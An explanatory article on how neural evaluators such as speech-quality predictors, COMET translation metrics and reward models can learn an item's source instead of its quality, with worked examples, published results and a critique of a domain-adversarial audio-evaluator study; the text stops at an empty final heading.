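# Shortcut learning in neural evaluators: how a model trained on human ratings can learn the source of an item instead of its quality

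## How a scoring model can learn where an item came from instead of how good it is

A neural evaluator is a neural network trained on human ratings or preferences to score the quality of new items, such as synthetic voice recordings, machine translations or chatbot answers. Developers use evaluators because human judgment is slow and expensive to collect, and they decide how far to trust one by comparing its scores with people's ratings. These can agree closely even when the evaluator measures little about the items themselves. Average ratings often differ substantially between datasets, genres or authors, so an evaluator can predict much of an item's rating by recognising where the item came from. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of solution a shortcut.

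### Three kinds of evaluator

In speech and audio research, the human score is usually a mean opinion score, or MOS. Listeners rate one recording at a time, most often from 1 to 5, and their ratings are averaged. Huang, Cooper and Toda (2024), in *MOS-Bench*, a collection of datasets for testing speech-quality predictors, describe a simple design called SSL-MOS. It adds one linear layer to a network already trained on a large amount of unlabelled speech, and this layer turns the network's output into a score. Predictors of this family can look very accurate. *UTMOS* (2022) won the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge, a public competition, with a correlation of 0.959 with human ratings, but the test recordings largely resembled the training recordings.

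Translation researchers use a similar tool, COMET, the most popular family of neural translation metrics. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that COMET's developers start from a multilingual language model and add a small network that outputs a number. The input is the original sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation (one version omits the reference). The model is trained to predict scores from human annotators, mostly numbers from 0 to 100.

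A reward model takes a user's prompt and one chatbot answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers use this score in place of human judgment when they train a language model or select among its outputs. The reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person has seen several answers to the same prompt and said which is better. Training on comparisons strongly affects which shortcuts the model can learn.

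All three have the same two parts. An encoder turns the item x into an embedding e(x), a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, and a scoring head turns the embedding into a score. In the simplest case the head is linear:

score(x) = w · e(x) + b

The encoder's embedding of an item usually includes traces of the microphone, the language, the topic or the writing style. If one direction in the embedding space separates the items of one dataset from those of another, a weight on that direction adds a fixed bonus to every item from one of the two datasets. This can happen even if the network never receives a dataset label.

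### Sources and shortcuts

The source of an item is where it came from: its dataset, genre, publisher, listening test, or the model that wrote it. Many papers say "domain" for the same thing. (Translation researchers also use "source" for the sentence that a system translates. "Original sentence" is the safer name for that.)

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They classify the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training data. Others also work on new data from the same distribution, such as a test set split off at random from the same dataset. A shortcut is a rule of this second kind that fails on data that differs systematically from the training data, because the correlation it relies on has changed. The intended rule still works on such data.

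Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned position instead of shape. An older name for such cases is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, involuntary movements of the person asking the question.

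A random split is a poor way to check whether an evaluator has learned this shortcut. If a developer pools recordings from five listening tests and randomly holds out a tenth of them, all five tests will appear in both the training and held-out data, and so will any link between source and rating. Knowing the source will then help the model predict ratings as much on the held-out recordings as it did in training.

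### An example with two sources

Three measures of agreement between model scores and human scores are common. Mean squared error is the average of the squared difference between the two scores, and many evaluators learn by minimising it. Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two sets of scores agree on the order of the items.

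For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of items from two sources, A and B. Human ratings average 2 in A and 4 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each source. The overall average is 3. Each source's average is one point away from it, which contributes 1² = 1 to the variance of all the ratings. The spread within the sources contributes another 0.5² = 0.25, so the total variance is 1.25.

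A model that gives every item a 3 has a mean squared error of 1.25. A model that gives every item from A a 2 and every item from B a 4 has an error of 0.25. Its scores have a covariance of 1 with the human ratings and a standard deviation of 1, and the ratings have a standard deviation of √1.25, so the Pearson correlation is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. (The Spearman correlation is about 0.86 if the ratings within each source follow a bell curve.) This model cannot rank two items from the same source, because it gives them the same score, yet most people would take a correlation of 0.89 as a sign of a good evaluator.

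The figure of 0.89 is a pooled correlation, which covers items from all sources together. The within-source correlation is the same calculation done separately inside each source, usually followed by an average. A few imaginary models show how far apart the two can be:

| Model's answer | Mean squared error | Pooled correlation | Within-source correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.25 | none | none |
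| The average of the item's source | 0.25 | 0.89 | none |
| 3, plus the item's exact distance from its source's average | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| The source average, plus a modest signal about the item | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The model in the third row ranks the items within each source perfectly, but its pooled correlation is half that of the model that cannot rank them at all. Anyone who used the pooled correlation to choose between these two models would pick the wrong one for comparing items within a source. In the last row, going from no ability to rank items within a source to a moderate ability raises the pooled correlation only from 0.89 to 0.92, a gain that is easy to overlook.

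The example also explains why training finds the source so readily. Of the 1.25 points of squared error a model could remove, the source accounts for 1.00 and everything else about the items accounts for 0.25. In general, if B is the variance of the source averages and W is the variance inside the sources, a model that knows only the source reaches a pooled correlation of √(B/(B + W)). The damage a source shortcut can do therefore depends heavily on how large B is relative to W. If the source averages were 2.9 and 3.1 and W stayed the same, the correlation would be only about 0.20.

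### Pooled and within-source agreement in real data

A closely similar case comes from medicine, where the labels are diagnoses instead of quality ratings. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of which showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, 1.2% of which did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the National Institutes of Health.

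Those figures alone do not prove that the network used the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues also assembled training sets with a fixed number of patients from each hospital and a fixed overall pneumonia rate, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, the network did better on pooled test images than one trained on equal rates, but the gain did not carry over to images from a third hospital group. The division of cases was the only thing they had deliberately changed, so the gain is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital. A separate network showed that this cue was available by identifying the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from either one.

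Speech data shows the same gap between pooled and per-dataset correlation. In *AlignNet*, Pieper and Voran (2024) trained one predictor on four listening-test datasets. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.80, 0.60, 0.86 and 0.75 on the separate datasets and 0.88 on all of them together, higher than on any one. Part of this gap may come from a difference in rating scales. Predictors trained on any one of the other three datasets miss the ratings in the fourth, a set of noisy and reverberant recordings from Indiana University, by 3.0 to 4.2 points, and the largest possible error on a 1-to-5 scale is 4. If the Indiana ratings use a wider scale, pooling them with the rest would raise the correlation of any model that can distinguish Indiana recordings from the others.

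*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced metrics that lack information they need to judge a translation. One of them receives only the original sentence, not the translation it has to score. It can therefore learn only which sentences tend to get bad translations, for example because they are long. In this case, each original sentence is a source, and its items are the translations that many systems produced of it. On Chinese-to-English data from the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), this metric had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.540 with human scores, compared with 0.396 for COMET, a metric that does see the translation. Within each sentence, its correlation was 0.000, because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, while COMET's was 0.364.

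The choice of measure also changes which metrics rank highest. GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 and was not trained on human translation scores, ranked seventh in the pooled comparison but joint first in the within-sentence comparison. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the top metrics on the pooled measure, correlated more strongly with the blind metric (0.750) than with human scores (0.650). On this basis, Perrella and colleagues warn that trained metrics may exploit the same patterns as the blind metric. They also note that XCOMET-Ensemble and the blind metric share a type of network, a training objective and most of their training data, which probably explains some of the resemblance.

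According to *Ties Matter* (2023), WMT's organisers historically grouped translations by original sentence, switched to the pooled calculation in 2021 and reported both in 2022. A reasonable argument for pooling is that only the pooled figure tests whether a metric can tell good translations from bad regardless of the original sentence. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) has since used blind metrics to compare ways of calculating agreement, on the reasoning that a sound method should rank them low.

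### Why ratings differ between sources

Sometimes quality really does differ between sources. Zouhar and colleagues report average human scores for each translation direction in the WMT data, ranging from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the spread to factors such as the amount of training data, the similarity of the two languages and how much interest a direction attracts. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Robust Generative Audio Quality Assessment* that music datasets score much higher on complexity than speech datasets.

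The other reason is that people use the rating scale differently in each study. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale whatever they hear, which psychologists call range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it by repeating a listening test of 187 speech systems with only the best half, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11. No recording from those 11 systems had received a rating of 1 in the original test, but many did when listeners heard nothing worse. One system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale, although its recordings were the same. The listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high ratings more often than low ones.

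Pieper and Voran cite an earlier experiment with even larger shifts, in which the same audio file scored anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5 in five tests that differed only in the range of other recordings they included. Speech researchers call this the corpus effect. *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models* (2021) treats it as a mixture of offsets and slopes, so one test may stretch the scale relative to another as well as move all the ratings up or down by a constant. *Unseen but not Unknown* (2026) still lists the effect among the problems that anyone training on several datasets has to deal with.

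If source B averages two points more than source A, the items in B may be better, or the raters in B may have had worse items to compare them with, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. Separating the two causes requires some overlap between the tests, such as recordings that appear in both. Listening tests used to include a standard reference signal for this purpose, but Pieper and Voran report that the practice has become uncommon.

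Whether an evaluator should use an item's source depends on why ratings differ between sources. If quality differs, the source is real but crude evidence about an item, and it misleads mainly when a good item comes from a weak source or when the sources change. If only the use of the scale differs, the source gives no information about quality, but an evaluator can't predict the ratings accurately without it. For example, a network given the same recording with a target of 1.8 in one dataset and 4.5 in another can at best predict a value in between unless it can tell the datasets apart. Learning the source therefore reduces the training loss in both cases.

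Two experiments by Zouhar and colleagues show that COMET learns such patterns. In the first, they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the English-to-Chinese training data, and the retrained model's average score for a fixed set of test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. When they instead removed the highest-scoring quarter, it fell to 0.751. In the second, they put a tag with the year of the WMT data before each training translation. Human scores averaged 0.721 in the 2019 data and 0.749 in the 2021 data. At test time they changed only the tag, and the model's average score was 0.737 with the 2019 tag and 0.749 with the 2021 tag. The tag must have caused this difference, though the difference is small and the tag made the source far more explicit than it normally is.

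*Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) reports that average voice pitch had almost no relation to listeners' ratings (a correlation of −0.06), but correlated strongly with the scores of most speech-quality models tested. The models differed, and training on singing may explain part of the difference. In singing data, high voices and long notes are common and go with high ratings, so models trained on it may have learned to respond to these features in the opposite direction from models trained only on speech. If so, a pattern specific to the singing datasets carried over into the scores of ordinary speech.

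### What changes when the data consists of comparisons

Reward models learn from pairs of answers, and this rules out one kind of source shortcut entirely. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward that the model gives to answer y on prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is then

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

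The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the person chose. Training lowers the loss by pushing the rewards of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

Now suppose that the reward contains a bonus c(x) that depends only on the prompt, for instance a higher reward for anything about cooking. Let q(x, y) be the rest of the reward, so that r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x). Then

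r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = q(x, y1) + c(x) − q(x, y2) − c(x) = q(x, y1) − q(x, y2)

Both answers receive the same bonus c(x), so it cancels when their scores are compared. The loss is the same whatever c(x) is, and training does not push the model to create such a bonus. The topic of the prompt therefore cannot act as a shortcut in this way, nor can anything else that both answers share, such as the dataset the pair came from. A metric like COMET, by contrast, predicts one score at a time and lowers its error by learning which sentences are hard.

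The subtraction cancels only a bonus that is equal for both answers. A rule such as "on programming questions, prefer the longer answer" depends on the topic but does not cancel, because the two answers differ in length. The loss also does not depend on c(x), so it does not keep c(x) at zero. A finished reward model may well give systematically higher rewards on some topics than on others, so its rewards for answers to different prompts cannot be safely compared.

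The identity of the model that wrote each answer can affect the predicted preference, because the two answers in a pair can come from different models. Suppose the reward includes a bonus a(m) for answers by model m. For a pair written by models M and N, the difference in reward then includes a(M) − a(N), which does not cancel. If people prefer M's answers to N's 80% of the time, a reward model that recognises the two styles and gives M a bonus of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 over N predicts exactly that rate. It picks the preferred answer in 80% of such pairs without comparing what the answers say, and its average loss falls from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50. When the same model wrote both answers, the bonuses cancel and the reward model does no better than chance.

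Whether a dataset offers this shortcut depends on how its makers collected it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports that reward models do respond to author identity, and it uses two datasets that differ in this respect. In PRISM, the first turn of a conversation compares answers from different models, drawn from a pool of 21, while in later turns both answers come from one model. In COMMUNITY, all the candidate answers in a turn come from one model, so a bonus for the author cancels out, as a bonus for the prompt does.

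### Where the fault might lie

Researchers who agree on this mechanism can still disagree about where the fault lies. Some place it in the learned features. They argue that if the embedding reveals an item's source, the scoring head may learn to use it, so training should remove source identity from the embedding. Others place the fault in the data and the tests, because a model can use the source to predict ratings when they differ by source, and pooled correlations on familiar sources don't reveal that it has done so. A third view is that an embedding may encode the source harmlessly or even usefully, and that a fault exists only if the final score depends on the source when it should depend on quality. *UTMOS*, for example, deliberately gave its model a label for each dataset.

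## The case for removing source identity from the features

The case for removing source identity from an evaluator's features rests on evidence that, when several features predict the label, networks tend to learn the one that is easiest to extract and may ignore others that predict the label better. The source is usually easy to extract because it leaves traces on every item in a dataset. On this view, an evaluator trained on several datasets will learn to rely on the source unless its training prevents this, and more ratings of the same kind will not change that.

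### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn easy rules, and some researchers have used it to explain why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed datasets to show its drawbacks. In one, each item is a list of 50 numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 also separates the classes perfectly, but the classes alternate in five bands along its range, so a rule based on it needs four thresholds.

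Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network relied on by shuffling some of them between test items, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all the complex numbers had no effect on its predictions, even in a version with 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex numbers, since they reached 100% accuracy on data without the simple one.

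The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks learned to classify these perfectly from the digit alone, and swapping the photographs made no difference. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, can distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

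Evaluators resemble a harder case, in which the simple feature is also less reliable. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that no rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, while each complex number still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy number and got about 95% of the test items right. Combining several networks did not make them use the complex numbers, and neither did adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to cause mistakes.

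These datasets are artificial, and the networks may learn more than their predictions show. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the stacked pictures and reports that networks do respond to the photograph when the analysis keeps only their top-ranked components. If so, a network can contain a useful feature that doesn't affect its output. An evaluator's encoder might then already represent quality well, even while its score depends on the source.

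### Predictivity and availability

The number of thresholds a rule needs is hard to count when the input is a voice recording. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general description, using two separate properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the earlier example with two sources, predictivity depends on how far apart their average ratings are, while availability depends on what distinguishes their recordings, which could be a loud hum or a barely detectable difference in compression.

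Hermann and colleagues varied the two independently. Each item in their data has two hidden numbers, a shortcut s and a core feature c, and the network receives

x = α_s · s · w_s + α_c · c · w_c

Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and α_s and α_c set how large each feature appears. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the hidden number matches the label. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label, so an ideal classifier would give the same answers whatever the values of α. Hermann and colleagues defined shortcut bias as how much more weight a network gives the shortcut than that ideal classifier does.

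When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks favoured the larger one. When the shortcut had a predictivity of only 0.85 but was 64 times as large, networks still relied on it too much, and deeper ones more so. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it. Hermann and colleagues derived this difference mathematically for a simplified two-layer network. In photographs of birds, a standard image network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on images where the background suggested the wrong kind of bird.

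The background has an advantage because it covers so much of the picture, and something similar probably applies to sound. A microphone or a room affects the whole recording, whereas a mispronounced word lasts a fraction of a second. Some evaluators, such as the audio predictor that Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, also average their features over time, which favours whatever is present throughout. This is an argument by analogy, however, because Hermann and colleagues worked with images and artificial data and did not test any evaluators.

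*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the true label, so availability and correlation are not fully separate in practice. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that simplicity bias can also protect a network from a shortcut. Its experiments add a misleading pixel to pictures of digits and compare two algorithms for updating a network's weights. Stochastic gradient descent has the stronger simplicity bias, while Muon learns features more evenly. Gradient descent did better while the pixel was faint, because the digit was the more prominent feature, but Muon overtook it as the pixel became brighter. The case against source features therefore depends on the source being more prominent than quality, which is plausible for many collections of datasets but would have to be checked by the developer.

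### Why more data may not help

A natural reply is that a network with enough data will eventually learn the better rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this happens. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The cost of a rule is

cost = L + N · D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training items, and D is the average number of extra bits per item that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A simple rule has a small L and a complex but accurate one has a small D. The complex rule becomes cheaper once

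N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

For example, if a rule based on quality takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut based on background noise but saves half a bit per item, the quality rule gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 4,000 items.

The argument so far favours collecting more data, but Marty and colleagues also consider a rule that infers which source an item came from and then makes the best prediction for that source. On familiar sources, no rule that ignores the source can predict better. If this rule is complicated, a network will learn it only when N is large, so there may be a middle range of N in which the network uses the intended features and a higher range in which it relies on the source again. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours, which were a simple but unreliable cue, and watermarks, which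 were reliable but had to be memorised. As the amount of data grew, networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts.

An item's source can be both easy to recognise and useful for predicting ratings, in which case it has an advantage as a feature whether the evaluator is trained on a little data or a lot. More ratings from the same datasets would make each source's average rating clearer without making source any less predictive.

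### An experiment with digits and textures

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how a classifier's use of a shortcut grows with the shortcut's reliability. They assigned a different texture to each of the ten digits, added these textures to pictures of handwritten digits, and varied how often the texture matched the digit during training. They then tested the classifier on pictures with the same share of matches as in training, and on pictures whose texture always belonged to a different digit.

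| Texture matches digit in training | Accuracy, same share of matches | Accuracy, texture and digit conflict | Texture's digit chosen in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The standard test did not reveal the problem, because accuracy on it rose from row to row while the classifier lost its ability to recognise digits with the wrong texture. When texture predicted the digit perfectly, the classifier was right on 98.7% of the matched pictures and 0.5% of the conflicting ones, fewer than it would get by guessing.

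The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, trained on features from ten fixed image representations, and the figures are averages over all ten. Park and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so the digit was no harder to read from the features in the last row than in the first, where the classifier recognised it 58.9% of the time despite the textures. The classifier simply had no reason to use it. An evaluator with a frozen encoder and a linear scoring head is in much the same position if its embedding contains a clear signal of the source and the ratings depend strongly on the source. (A source rarely predicts a rating perfectly, so the rows for 50% and 75% are the closer comparison.)

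When Park and colleagues made the pictures less clear but left the texture perfectly predictive, accuracy on conflicting pictures was still only 0.038. Making the texture unreliable did work, but the benefit did not last. In a similar experiment with photographs of objects, they trained whole networks instead of a classifier on fixed features. Networks trained with textures that were predictive only at chance level got 30.5% of the conflicting photographs right. After one further pass through training data with perfectly predictive textures, they got 4.7% right, and after 48 passes they got none right. An evaluator that a developer later fine-tunes on new ratings could come to rely on the source in the same way, so whatever prevents the shortcut has to stay in place throughout training.

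### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known way to build such a constraint into training comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Domain-adversarial training adds a branch to the evaluator. This branch receives the same embedding as the scoring head and predicts the item's source. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder turns an item into an embedding, which goes to both the scoring head and the source branch.
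2. The scoring head's weights change so as to reduce the error in the score, L_score.
3. The source branch's weights change so as to reduce the error in the predicted source, L_source. The branch therefore keeps improving at recognising sources.
4. The encoder's weights change so as to reduce L_score and increase L_source. The encoder therefore keeps the information that the scoring head needs and loses whatever the branch uses to recognise the source.

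If θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the step size, the update in the last step is

θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_score/∂θ − λ · ∂L_source/∂θ )

With a plus sign before λ, as in ordinary training, the encoder would help the branch. Ganin and Lempitsky obtain the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the branch. This layer passes the embedding forward unchanged, but multiplies the error signal by −λ as it travels back from the branch to the encoder. λ sets how strongly training works against source information. After training, the developer can discard the branch.

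For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for an item from source B and −1 for an item from source A, and the branch multiplies this coordinate by 2 to tell them apart. For the item from B, the branch gives a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 that it comes from B. The derivative of the branch's loss with respect to the coordinate is −2 × (1 − 0.88) ≈ −0.24, so ordinary training would raise the coordinate and make B easier to recognise. With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.24 into +0.12, and training lowers the coordinate instead. For the item from A, the signs are reversed and the coordinate rises, so the embeddings of the two sources move closer together. If they end up with the same range of values in every direction, the scoring head can no longer add a bonus for either source.

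L_score, by contrast, rewards an encoder that keeps the sources apart, because knowing the source can reduce the error. In the earlier two-source example, it removed 1.00 of the 1.25 points of squared error. How much source information remains in the features depends on λ and on how well the branch detects it.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, explain why this should help on new data. They rely on a theorem about a classifier that learns from labelled items in one domain and has to work in another. Leaving out terms for sample size, it says that

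error in new domain ≤ error in training domain + distance between domains + β

The distance is large when a classifier can use the features to tell the two domains apart, and zero when it can do no better than guess. The last term, β, is small only if a single rule works well in both domains. Domain-adversarial training reduces the distance and the training error together.

Applying the theorem requires examples from the new domain, though not their labels, because without such examples a developer cannot train the features to make the two domains look alike. A developer who has only the training datasets can make those indistinguishable from one another, but the theorem does not guarantee that the resulting features will also ignore whatever is peculiar to the next dataset.

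### An audio evaluator trained against its sources

In *Robust Generative Audio Quality Assessment*, Huang and colleagues applied the method to an evaluator for speech, music and other sounds. They trained it on 2,544 natural recordings from six datasets and used another 232 for validation. EARS, LibriTTS and Common Voice supplied the speech, MUSDB18 and MusicCaps the music, and AudioSet the general sounds. The ratings come from a collection that Tjandra and colleagues released, in which ten trained listeners rated each clip from 1 to 10 on four aspects:

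- production quality, the technical quality of the recording;
- production complexity, roughly how many components the sound has;
- content enjoyment, how much the listener likes it;
- content usefulness, how useful it would be as material for other work.

The test set contains 3,060 clips, 85 from each of 36 speech, sound and music generators. The model was not trained on any of them. The clips come from a public competition that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (the first author is a different Huang).

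The evaluator consists of XLS-R, a large speech model whose weights stay fixed, and a smaller trainable network called MultiGauss, which predicts all four ratings. Gradient reversal can therefore only affect how much source information the trainable layers pass on.

Huang and colleagues compared three sets of labels for the adversarial branch: the six dataset names, eight groups of similar-sounding clips found by a clustering algorithm, and random labels as a control. They also tried two ordinary methods of reducing overfitting: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and heavy dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

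To compare the results, they averaged the scores of all the clips from each generator and then calculated the mean squared error and Spearman rank correlation over the 36 averages. The errors, where lower is better, were:

| Training method | Production quality | Production complexity | Content enjoyment | Content usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.557 | 1.093 | 1.841 | 0.945 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.472 | 0.962 | 1.634 | 0.874 |
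| Heavy dropout | 0.649 | 1.894 | 2.182 | 1.060 |
| Adversarial, dataset labels | 0.413 | 0.747 | 1.581 | 0.855 |
| Adversarial, clustered labels | 0.479 | 0.928 | 1.605 | 0.835 |
| Adversarial, random labels | 0.390 | 0.945 | 1.689 | 0.789 |

The rank correlations, where higher is better, were:

| Training method | Production quality | Production complexity | Content enjoyment | Content usefulness |
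|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.961 |
| L2 regularisation | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| Heavy dropout | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Adversarial, dataset labels | 0.940 | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Adversarial, clustered labels | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.963 |
| Adversarial, random labels | 0.941 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.959 |

A source shortcut should do the most damage to predictions of production complexity, because music scores much higher on it than speech does. Dataset labels also helped most clearly on this measure. The squared error fell from 1.093 to 0.747, so the typical error for a generator fell from about 1.05 points to 0.86 on the ten-point scale. The rank correlation rose from 0.947 to 0.969, which with 36 generators means the typical ranking error fell from about 3.4 places to 2.6.

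Huang and colleagues conclude that the baseline used dataset identity as a shortcut and that adversarial training removed the shortcut. They add that dataset names are the best labels for complexity and enjoyment, while clusters are best for production quality and usefulness. They found the same pattern with a second evaluator, which was built on a different speech model and fully fine-tuned.

They support this reading with plots of the embeddings of the natural validation clips. The plots use UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into a map while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. In the baseline's map, the clips from one dataset form a tight cluster, although they differ widely in complexity. After adversarial training, the datasets overlap and complexity changes gradually across the map. In a three-dimensional version with predicted score as height, the baseline's points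 form scattered groups and the adversarial model's form a single column.

### Did the gains come from removing the source?

The source of most clips can still be identified from the embedding, although the maps suggest that this information has largely disappeared. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple model that tries to read a property from the embeddings, to identify the dataset of each clip. It succeeded for 90.9% of clips with the baseline, 87.5% after adversarial training on dataset labels, and 92.2% after training on clustered labels.

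Huang and colleagues give no figure for comparison, such as the accuracy of always naming the most common dataset, but the published collection allows an estimate. AudioSet supplied 1,000 of the collection's 2,950 clips, so always naming AudioSet would be right about 34% of the time. Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2,776 of the clips, which puts the figure between 30% and 36%, depending on which clips were missing. An accuracy of 87.5% is far above that. Adversarial training removed only a small part of the source information that a linear model can recover.

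Even the small drop is uncertain. The three accuracies exactly match 211, 203 and 214 correct answers out of 232, so the probe was probably tested on the 232 validation clips. If so, dataset labels made a difference of eight clips, which could be chance.

The clustered labels also make it harder to attribute the gains to removing source identity. The model trained on them revealed the source slightly more clearly than the baseline, yet it had a lower error on all four aspects and the best ranking on two. Huang and colleagues explain that the clusters organise the embedding in a useful way, which may be right but is a different mechanism.

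Random labels are a more direct test because they have nothing to do with a clip's source. But adversarial training on them gave the lowest error of any method on production quality (0.390) and usefulness (0.789). On complexity, it reduced error by about 43% as much as training on dataset labels did, and raised rank correlation by half as much. This may be because the branch can only predict random labels by memorising individual clips, so reversing its gradient makes the encoder less likely to keep details that identify them. That would reduce overfitting, which is a real danger with 2,544 clips. L2 regularisation also reduced the error on every aspect.

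Huang and colleagues reply that ranking matters more than error, since developers mainly want to know which generator is best, and that one of their two methods has the highest rank correlation on every aspect. This is true, but they choose the better of the two methods for each aspect. Random labels ranked the generators better than clustered labels did on complexity and enjoyment, slightly better than dataset labels did on production quality, and as well as dataset labels did on usefulness. Huang and colleagues also seem to have used the test data to choose the number of clusters. They settled on eight after trying several values, and the improvements they report for eight clusters in that comparison match those on the test clips. Some of the advantage may therefore come from these choices.

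The comparison with random labels is also uneven because Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for dataset labels but to 0.1 for clustered and random labels. Any difference between dataset and random labels could therefore reflect the strength of the adversarial training as well as the meaning of the labels.

Huang and colleagues also used probes to measure how well the embeddings predict the ratings of natural clips. For complexity, the rank correlation fell from 0.891 in the baseline to 0.879 after training on dataset labels. They interpret the fall as the loss of a shortcut that had inflated the baseline's figure. The embeddings could equally have lost real information about complexity, since recognising music is a legitimate way to predict that a clip has many components. Correlations within each source would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only the pooled figure.

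The test clips do not settle the matter either, because they are a lenient test for a source shortcut. According to *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025*, the organisers took the material for the generators from LibriTTS-P, AudioCaps and MusicCaps. The generators were new to the evaluator, but much of the content resembled its training data. An evaluator that had learned to rate clips like those in LibriTTS as simple and clips like those in MusicCaps as complex would still score higher for it when ranking 36 generators of speech, sound and music together.

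It is also unclear whether a shortage of data causes the problem, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The competition's baseline was trained on about 500 hours of rated audio, yet it ranked between seventh and tenth on the four aspects, behind most of the competing teams, most of which had used only the small public collection. This is weak evidence because the models differed in other ways, but it fits the earlier point that more ratings do not necessarily remove a shortcut.

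### What the study still supports

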